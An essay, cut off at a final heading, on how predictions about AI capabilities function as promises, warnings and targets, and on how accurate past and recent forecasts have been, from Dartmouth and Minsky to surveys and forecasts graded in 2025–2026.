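# The social functions of AI capability predictions

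## What can a prediction about AI do besides being right or wrong?

People have predicted what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and when, since the field began in the 1950s. A capability forecast is a claim that AI will be able to do a particular thing, usually by a certain date. Some forecasts concern one task, such as beating the world chess champion. Others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most or all intellectual work. A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will reach AGI or some other high level of ability.

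Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) may require a system to match people at most intellectual tasks or at all of them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the stricter definition, a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. A machine could match people at most intellectual work years before it matched them at all of it, so two forecasters whose timelines differ by a decade may expect the same machines and disagree only about which of them count as AGI.

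Funding for AI has risen and fallen with hopes for it, and a period of reduced funding and interest after disappointed hopes is called an AI winter. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, counts two American booms between 1956 and 1996, both ending in a bust, and a third that began in the 21st century. Funders, recruits and governments had to decide how to respond to each forecast long before its date arrived, so forecasts had consequences whether or not they came true.

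### One sentence, several uses

An economist who says in a survey that "machines will do an accountant's work within ten years" is reporting a belief. She has no particular stake in it, and it makes sense to ask how sure she is and what would count as doing the work. When the founder of a software company says the same thing to an investor, it becomes a promise, meaning a forecast that the speaker openly or implicitly commits to helping come true. The investor takes it as a description of what the money will buy.

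The head of an accountants' association may make the same prediction to persuade members to retrain. This is a warning, a forecast meant to get people to prevent or prepare for what it describes. An adviser who tells a minister that a foreign country will have such machines first unless the government acts is making a race claim. A research director who makes the prediction to her own staff is setting a target. The staff can plan their work around the date, as chipmakers did for decades with Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate.

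Predictions fail in different ways depending on their purpose. An economist fails if her forecast is wrong, but a founder can fail even if the forecast comes true, when a competitor's product arrives on time and the founder's company has nothing to sell. A warning may turn out false because people heeded it. A team that misses its target by a year may still be further along than it would have been without the target.

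Speakers also address several audiences at once. When the head of an AI company gives a date for AGI in an interview, investors may hear a promise, legislators may hear a warning, and the company's engineers learn what their employer wants from them. Which kind of forecast it is depends on the speaker, the audience, and what each wanted from the other, as well as the wording, and the speaker and the audience may disagree about it.

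### Promises and threats

Garvey's history draws on speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy of language about what people do by speaking. A judge who says "I sentence you" is passing the sentence rather than describing it. Philosophers call this an illocutionary act. Promising is another, because saying "I promise" commits the speaker to a "future course of action", a phrase Garvey borrows.

Garvey extends the idea to statements whose speakers did not call them promises, including the "predictions" that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made in the late 1950s. This seems right when the speakers are building the technology themselves and want support for it. It works less well for bystanders, such as an economist who forecasts AI timelines but has not undertaken to build anything.

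Garvey argues, more contentiously, that "a threat is just as good as a promise" because both commit the speaker to a course of action. In ordinary speech-act theory, a threat commits the speaker to doing something the hearer will not like. In Garvey's main case, however, Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist, told American audiences in the early 1980s that a Japanese government project threatened their country's economic position. He was describing what somebody else would do and had no power to carry it out or stop it. "Race claim" is a more exact name for this than "threat". If Feigenbaum committed himself to anything, it was the implied promise that American researchers could compete with Japan if somebody funded them.

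Much of Garvey's comparison still holds after this correction. People who forecast great benefits from a machine and people who forecast great harm from it both stake their credibility on the machine working. Garvey, following Nietzsche, treats the right to make promises as something that people earn and a whole field can lose. After enough broken promises, funders discount the next one, and researchers who still need money have a reason to look for another way of talking about the future.

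### Expectations as a working tool

Sociologists of technology reached a similar view by studying laboratories, companies and ministries. Their field, the sociology of expectations, studies how statements about future technology affect the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. A researcher who takes this approach to gene therapy studies how doctors and firms use the prospect of a cure to raise money, organise their work and cope with uncertainty, rather than whether the therapy will cure people. The field's name was established by 2006, when Borup, Brown and colleagues published *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

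Much of this work goes back to a Dutch thesis, Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993), which studied expectations at three levels. Inside the chemical company AKZO, expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it. A community formed around membrane technology because of a possible future product. Van Lente used the third case, the worldwide race for high-definition television, to study the promise of technology in western culture as a whole.

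A manager can use a prediction to justify spending on work that has produced nothing yet, and researchers can use one to choose which few of many possible experiments to run. Shared expectations also coordinate people who never meet. A chip designer and an electricity company that believe the same forecast can make compatible investments without a contract. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, add that a vision of a future technology usually includes a script with roles for its developers and users, and that people orient themselves by these roles.

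Van Lente mainly argues that people convert promises into requirements. The process, which later writers call the promise-requirement cycle, runs roughly as follows. Researchers make a general, often vague promise. A funder accepts it and gives them money and some protection from competing demands. The funder and the researchers then have to define the promise, so they write down functions, specifications and milestones. The researchers must now deliver what they once said might be possible. When results come in, the parties compare them with the milestones and renew, narrow or drop the promise, and another round starts. Borup and Konrad note that the gap between promise and technology may shrink over many rounds, but not always.

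The obligation also falls on the people who accept the promise. If a minister agrees that a technology is coming but the country is not investing in it, the minister has to explain why.

German AI is an example of this cycle. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, builds on van Lente's work with Arie Rip and treats AI as a "promising technology" whose ups and downs follow the promises people make for it. The study uses documents and 19 interviews with experts. In the 1970s a small group of young German scientists promised mainly scientific progress. Around 1980 the promises became commercial. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were supposed to diagnose illness and find minerals. Policymakers and companies began to expect commercial success, but expert systems spread slowly, and by the end of the decade many companies had cut their AI research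 sharply.

The first AI winter hurt American and British researchers but hardly affected their German colleagues. That fits the idea of the cycle, since the Germans had promised no products in the 1970s. But the German field was also tiny and had little to lose, and we cannot distinguish between the two explanations from one country's history.

Borup and Konrad describe a hype-disappointment cycle in which expectations strengthen for years, lose their influence more or less suddenly, and sometimes grow back later in a changed form. Konrad explains the suddenness by arguing that the results of a technical project are open to interpretation, and people interpret them in light of the same expectations the results are supposed to test. People see a half-working prototype as progress during a boom, but once the general mood has turned, they take a similar one as proof that the whole idea was unsound.

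A promise can also be too vague to attract investment. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines two areas of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery, in which open-ended promises influenced policymakers but left companies reluctant to invest. Nobody had spelled out what customers would want, so everyone waited for someone else to act first. Frank Geels and Wim Smit, whose work on failed technological futures Brown and Michael discuss, instead fault forecasters for imagining that a new technology will arrive in an otherwise unchanged society, and for overlooking how the two change each other.

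This literature is better at showing how expectations work than how much they matter. Its evidence comes mostly from case studies, many of them in fields famous for overpromising, such as gene therapy and nanotechnology. According to *About the network*, a page by a group of scholars called the Expectations Network, early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. People who study those fields will come to expect disappointment, but that expectation is not evidence about a forecast in a field that is meeting its promises. Another problem is that, as Brown and Michael point out, people tend to revise what they once expected to fit how things turned out, so what someone wrote at the time is better evidence than an interview twenty years later.

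In *Imagined Futures*, the German sociologist Jens Beckert extends the argument from technology to economic life in general. He asks, "What are expectations under conditions of uncertainty?" (quoted in Carrigan, 2019, *The sociology of expectations (and platform imaginaries)*). An insurer can calculate the odds of a house fire from past fires, but an investor in a new kind of machine has no such record. Beckert argues that people in the investor's position rely on "fictional expectations", pictures of the future that are not necessarily false and that they treat as true when making decisions.

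Carrigan's *The consequences of our expectations* summarises Beckert's list of what expectations about the future do, which overlaps with van Lente's findings. In Beckert's account, expectations give people a common focus and affect what they do. Because present reality does not constrain them, they can also prompt invention. Finally, because expectations decide where resources go, people have reason to try to influence them. Companies therefore have a motive to talk up their technology, and their competitors to talk it down.

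### Forecasts that change their own chances

A belief about the future sometimes influences what happens. Merton (1948) named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with an invented bank. The bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors then ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Merton also describes a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he spends his study time worrying, and then fails. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

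In a footnote to his essay, Merton calls the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because people change their behaviour in response to it. For example, the radio predicts a motorway jam at five o'clock, enough drivers leave early or take another road, and the motorway stays clear.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy required the original belief to be false. A looser definition is more useful for AI forecasts, because nobody can say whether a claim about a machine that does not exist yet is false. A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it makes it more likely to come true, and self-defeating if their belief makes it less likely. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, offers a test that fits this looser definition. When someone acts on a belief and it comes true, the test is whether a different belief would have led to a different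 result. If not, the belief merely reflected the facts.

Many AI forecasts contain one part that belief can influence and another that it can't. Suppose investors believe that a much larger AI model will be much more capable, pay for one, and turn out to be right. Whether greater size brings greater capability doesn't depend on what investors think, but whether and when anyone builds the model depends heavily on it. Belief can therefore greatly change when a capability arrives, though it can't make a bad method work, so forecasts that name a year are the most open to self-fulfilment.

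Biggs also explains why such effects are hard to prove. People inside a self-fulfilling process believe they are responding to the facts, and to an outside observer it looks as if they are. Experiments can tell the two situations apart on a small scale. Psychologists have told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had special promise, then compared those pupils' results with their classmates' at the end of the year. But nobody can randomly assign beliefs about AI to governments. Economic historians studying bank failures ask whether a bank's finances and the shocks it faced explain its collapse, and suspect a self-fulfilling panic only if those don't explain it. Researchers studying AI can similarly ask how much money would have come anyway, because computers were getting cheaper or the military wanted them, before crediting a forecast.

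### Motive, effect and truth

Arguments about AI forecasts often confuse why someone made the forecast, what effect it had, and whether it was true. Each question needs its own evidence. Evidence of motive includes what the speaker stood to gain and, most importantly, whether the speaker said the same thing to colleagues in private as in public. To judge the effect, we need to compare what the audience did with what it would probably have done without the forecast.

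A company that gains from a bold forecast may still be right, because the people with the most to gain are often those who have seen the newest results. Treating the motive as proof that the forecast is false is the most common mistake. A false forecast can also have lasting effects. German AI researchers failed to deliver the commercial success promised in the 1980s, yet one of them, whom Hirsch-Kreinsen quotes, judged in 1994 that the boom had left a research structure for AI "otherwise unequalled in Europe". This is an insider's judgement, but research institutes do continue after the promises that won their funding have failed.

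Claims about a prediction's effect are easily confused with claims about its truth, as in Belsunces Gonçalves's paper. The paper argues that AGI is a "sociotechnical fiction" whose promoters place their promises so far ahead that nobody can check them, while they keep receiving money. This account of the promises' effect could be true whether or not AGI arrives. But the paper also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible, which an analysis of what company leaders say cannot establish. The objection that the promises can't be checked applies much better to undated visions of a transformed civilisation than to a forecast that a system will pass a given test by a given year.

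The best evidence of whether a prediction was right is a scored forecast, which states a probability and a test that somebody later checks against what happened. Many of the best-known AI forecasts stated neither, so anyone grading them has to decide what the speaker would have accepted as success.

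## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) assessed predicted dates for human-level AI. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group worried about the dangers of advanced AI, had compiled by searching the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

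### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median answer. A few people had dated only a weaker machine than the one he wanted, or a much stronger one, and he used their dates unchanged. He also had to interpret vague phrases. Someone who says "within thirty years" may mean the thirtieth year or any of the thirty, and taking the midpoint of the second reading gives a date fifteen years earlier.

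The predicted dates varied widely. Experts often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions fell after 2100. The one cluster was between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made, where 34 of the 95 predictions placed human-level AI. One cynical explanation, already in circulation, was that forecasters favor twenty years because it is near enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call their evidence for such a preference weak, and it doesn't show the motive anyway, since honest people who have no idea also tend to say "about twenty years".

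Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau, which says that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala also tested this law, using the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law did not hold.

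Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) finding that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently counted the 62 predictions with that entry as expert and the other 33 as non-expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each in both groups.

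Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Of those working specifically on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups are small, and we can't tell from them whether working on AGI makes people optimistic or optimists choose to work on it.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) conceded the error but held to the broader conclusion that experts are bad at timelines. Experts still contradict each other, many old predictions have failed, and psychologists find that people develop expertise where they get quick feedback, which AGI forecasters lack. In the original paper, Armstrong and Sotala also noted that fifteen predictions had already failed, and they suspected the same errors in the newer ones because these had a similar spread of horizons. This argument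 is weaker than it looks, because a twenty-year prediction made in 2010 has the same horizon as one made in 1965 but doesn't fall due until 2030.

Both men worked at institutes that studied the dangers of advanced AI. A finding that nobody can predict when the danger will arrive did little to show that it was near, but it did support preparing for a wide range of dates.

### Hype that grew in the retelling

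In one of their entries, Armstrong and Sotala mistook a journalist, Brad Darrach, for an expert. His 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, contains one of the most quoted failed predictions in the history of AI. According to Darrach, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, said that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being".

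Minsky probably never made the remark that Darrach's article attributed to him. Muehlhauser (2016) collected the evidence from original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* According to two historians of AI, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when it appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells the name of the robot Shakey, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as able to explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. However, Minsky had a strong incentive to disown the remark. He later said that he had really believed AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of him endorsing that range before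 1981.

The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) still attributes the quotation to Minsky without mentioning the dispute. The site hardly needs the disputed quotation, because Minsky undoubtedly wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation".

In 1960, Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". The forecast has since lost its context. Simon went on to say that people would keep their comparative advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in face-to-face service. He expected plenty of human work to remain, which makes the forecast less extravagant, though still wrong about 1980.

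Some forecasters really were too optimistic. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had changed his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years. These dates were 16 and 24 years away when he gave them, within the range where predictions cluster in Armstrong and Sotala's data.

The claim that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines in twenty years rests on the forecasts of rather few people. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. He finds that few experts after that spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and that the excitement of the early 1980s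 was about commercial expert systems. He also notes that about 70% of the forecasts in one much-used collection come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

Muehlhauser wrote the review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder then looking into the risks of advanced AI. If past hype had been a good reason to ignore current forecasts, the case for funding work on those risks would have been weaker. But he quotes his sources at length, so readers can check them.

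Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think a careful person in AI's early years would not have known whose predictions to believe. By every reasonable measure, the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, deserved more trust than Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher criticizing AI from outside the field. But Dreyfus turned out to be right, and the scientists were wildly wrong.

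### What researchers say when somebody surveys them

Surveys avoid the bias toward famous forecasters because they include people whose opinions are not quoted elsewhere. In the largest published one, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060.

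Forecast dates have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, included some people who had answered an earlier survey in 2016. Their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The wording of the question matters more than either of these movements. The 2023 respondents' median date for machines that beat people at every task was 2047, but their date for the automation of every occupation was 2116, 69 years later. Yet a machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, adds that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, and that the field has too few resolved forecasts for anyone to calibrate on. The 2047 median is therefore better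 as a record of researchers' mood in 2023 than as a measurement of when such machines will arrive.

Some survey forecasts can already be checked, and the worst miss is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI made public a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026. A large team of AI agents had found it. The median estimate was about 28 years too late. By the end of November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems that people had resolved with substantial help from AI. Armstrong and Sotala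 had used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date.

More careful forecasters did better, though not well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions regularly gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. One of the best forecasts began almost as a joke. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should do so at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that mathematicians laughed at this extrapolation from two data points, which now looks conservative.

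### Forecasts that fell due in 2025 and 2026

The 2054 figure appears in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

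Todd has a stake in this result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing company hype. He also sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and scores his own forecasts. To his credit, he reports those scores in some detail, including several bad ones. One of the bad ones was for his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

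The panel's published figures mostly support Todd. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel's experts expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The actual score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's remark that he was "more bullish than most" holds for 2030, for which he forecast 97%, but is less clear for the near term, since he forecast only 32% by the end of 2026.

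The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* came much closer to the actual results. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Most came from its newsletter and social media, and they were fairly junior. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

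| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
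| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |

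The task lengths come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and represent the time a skilled person would need. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within five years guessed only about half the true revenue, which is surprising because one would expect hype to distort revenue forecasts the most. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third among the 421, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on the benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Todd may prove an exception, since he forecast revenue of $225 billion for the end of 2026 and now thinks that is too high.

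Epoch AI's figures don't support the idea that the AI Digest group did well because its members believed in fast progress. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

Todd attributes his errors partly to arithmetic. When a benchmark score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first step and adds two points each time will expect a score of 10% to rise to 12%, when on the exponential trend it rises to 20%. Todd also wasn't sure in early 2025 that a recent speed-up would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

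*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected a clerical mistake in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, after readers found that it had misreported the answers to a question about how other people would later judge AI's progress.

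The cautious majority of forecasters has been right about one subject, AI's economic effects. They expected no large change in output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

### How AI 2027 has held up

The AI Futures Project, a small group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as both a forecast and a warning. The forecast is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Because the story contains numbers, the group can grade it, which it does by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. A pace of 0.5 means that real progress has been half as fast.

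The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026, estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Taken individually, the 15 predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the project averaged by category and got the lower figure. Its next grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the pace at 70 to 90%. The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because by then the project had dropped some older predictions, including a mid-2025 benchmark forecast that actual scores missed by ten points.

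Some developments came faster than the story predicted. In September 2026, its leading company was earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion, while the real Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Other predictions have not come true. The Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies are less secure than they were in the story. The authors say their biggest error was predicting that public concern about AI would rise, since the survey they chose to measure it has shown no increase.

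The AI 2027 forecasters grade their own predictions and use the results in their next forecasts. If the 75% pace held, a system that could replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027. Todd adds that the dates in the story were the forecasters' single most likely ones, and that their median was later. The title therefore didn't mean that they gave AGI a better than even chance of arriving in 2027.

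### The company leaders' misses

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025, but it was not. On 31 August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Two days later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, compared the two statements in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) and accused Musk of quietly moving the date. He argued that Musk's errors are always the kind that raise his share price, and that most reporters repeat the predictions without checking his record. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply.

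Marcus's criticism of the missed date is well supported, but his claims about what AI can do are weaker. He says that AI has met approximately none of the ten challenges he set at the end of 2024, which include writing at the level of a Pulitzer Prize, but he both wrote the list and judged the results. He also has a stake in the outcome. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) reminds readers that he has warned since August 2023 that the business might be a dud, and every missed promise supports him. He has also underestimated AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and Todd recalls that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

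The other much-cited miss came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong under the name jessicata, marked this as false "in the relevant sense" for September 2025. Commenters disagreed about what that sense was. One thought Amodei had meant lines of code. Taylor replied that a simple script can generate endless lines, and that the code big companies adopt is a better measure. Another commenter cited an assessment that the claim was untrue even of Anthropic itself, measured by lines. The forecast was probably wrong on any reading, but how far off it was depends on what Amodei was counting.

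### Why the scorers disagree

Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated AI. Taylor, looking at predictions about 2025, finds mostly overestimates. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one forecast in five as a hit. These findings can all be right because they cover different predictions.

The Ledger's stated policy is to log the "loudest" forecasts, which helps a site that depends on publicity. Its one hit is a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its misses include forecasts by Musk and Amodei, and one about radiologists by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Predictions become famous partly because they are extreme, so a scorer who selects famous ones will find exaggeration. Taylor admits a similar bias, since people who make notable predictions about the next year or two tend to expect a lot of AI. The State of AI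 Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, includes about ten checkable predictions every year. The forecasters grade their own predictions, and they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 made from 2018 to 2025.

Someone scoring forecasts could just as easily choose a sceptic. Dan Luu, who writes about technology, did so in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was dying and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu says that he holds ordinary index funds and a few small early investments, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI laboratory.

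Lists of failed forecasts also catch early predictions sooner than late ones. A forecast that is too early can be marked wrong once its date passes, but one that is too late can't be until the event happens. The 2054 median could not have been listed as a failure before September 2026. Taylor's list already included Aidan McLau, who works in AI and had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked that forecast false. McLau was about nine months early, while the surveyed researchers were 28 years late.

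Scorers have almost as much freedom in defining a forecast's terms as in selecting which forecasts to score. "Smarter than any one human" can mean better at most things or better at everything, and Taylor marked Musk's forecast only "mostly false" because AI is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Sceptics can also change their definitions. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago cautious computer scientists, himself included, said the moment to panic would be when AI solved the Millennium problems. He complains that now that this has happened, some of them say they never doubted it and name a new threshold. Reviewers can reach opposite verdicts even on a fixed list of predictions. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's forecasts from the 1990s and found them surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's marks for himself were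 inaccurate. Luu reviewed the predictions of Kurzweil and other futurists in 2022 and found them generally wrong.

Todd's favorable assessment of company leaders allows for lateness. If they predict something in six months, he expects it in six to eighteen. Under that rule, Amodei had until September 2026. Musk's April 2024 forecast looked about 20 months ahead, so three times as long would give him until spring 2029, and a scorer applying the rule strictly could not yet call it a miss. Marking each forecast on its due date avoids this problem, but it counts a month's delay and an error of decades as equally wrong.

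## Did predictions win early AI its money, and did their failure take it away?

Most short histories of early AI say that researchers predicted thinking machines, the American military paid for them, the machines failed to appear, and the money stopped in the early 1970s. This account contains two causal claims, that predictions brought the money and that their failure drove it away. Both are easier to check than most claims about the effects of forecasts, because AI had so few funders before 1975. One foundation paid for the meeting that gave the field its name, and from 1962 one government agency paid for most of the American research.

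### A summer at Dartmouth

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon (1955) wrote to raise money for ten men to study the subject for two months in 1956. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They forecast that a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or to improve themselves.

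That claim is cautious, since it requires an advance on only one problem and sets no date for any machine. The proposal later makes a bolder claim, that computers might be too slow and too small but the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This suited the request for summer salaries, which would pay for time to think rather than for a computer.

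The vision did not charm the people with the money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, Warren Weaver and Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation were both sceptical at first. Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, draws on the Foundation's own file and adds that Morison doubted there would be money for so visionary a project. He pushed the applicants to invite a wider range of people. The Foundation then gave them $7,500, about half of what they wanted. (McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000, while Hertog, writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives $14,000.)

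The National Research Council thinks that McCarthy would not have had the Foundation's attention without Shannon, the founder of information theory. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that Shannon and Weaver had also published a book together. So the grand promise, if anything, hurt the application with this funder, and Shannon's standing made up for it.

The summer did not produce what the four had forecast. McCarthy had hoped to arrive with a model of a thinking machine that was nearly ready to program. Writing from memory in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he says that most people came for short periods, that there was "no real joint work" and no report, and that he doesn't believe they spent the whole grant. Ray Solomonoff's notes show that only three people stayed for all eight weeks, and that between three and eight attended on a given day.

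McCarthy recalls that in the spring of 1958 he and Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory at MIT, to let them start an AI laboratory, and that Wiesner was enthusiastic. The National Research Council dates the arrangement to September 1957 and reports that, without a written contract, Wiesner gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they supervised some of the laboratory's mathematics students in return.

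McCarthy credits the warm reception to the name. He had earlier edited a book with Shannon, who wanted a modest title that did not mention intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. For the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". The historian of computing Thomas Haigh develops this idea in the slides of a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. He calls AI "a discipline named after its unobtainable objective", and says the name justifies even a small project with limited goals as a step towards the grand one. The objective looks less clearly unobtainable now than it did in 2023, but his point about how the name helps sell projects doesn't depend on that. The name implies a goal but gives no date, so nobody can show that the field is late in reaching it.

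### Four predictions for 1967

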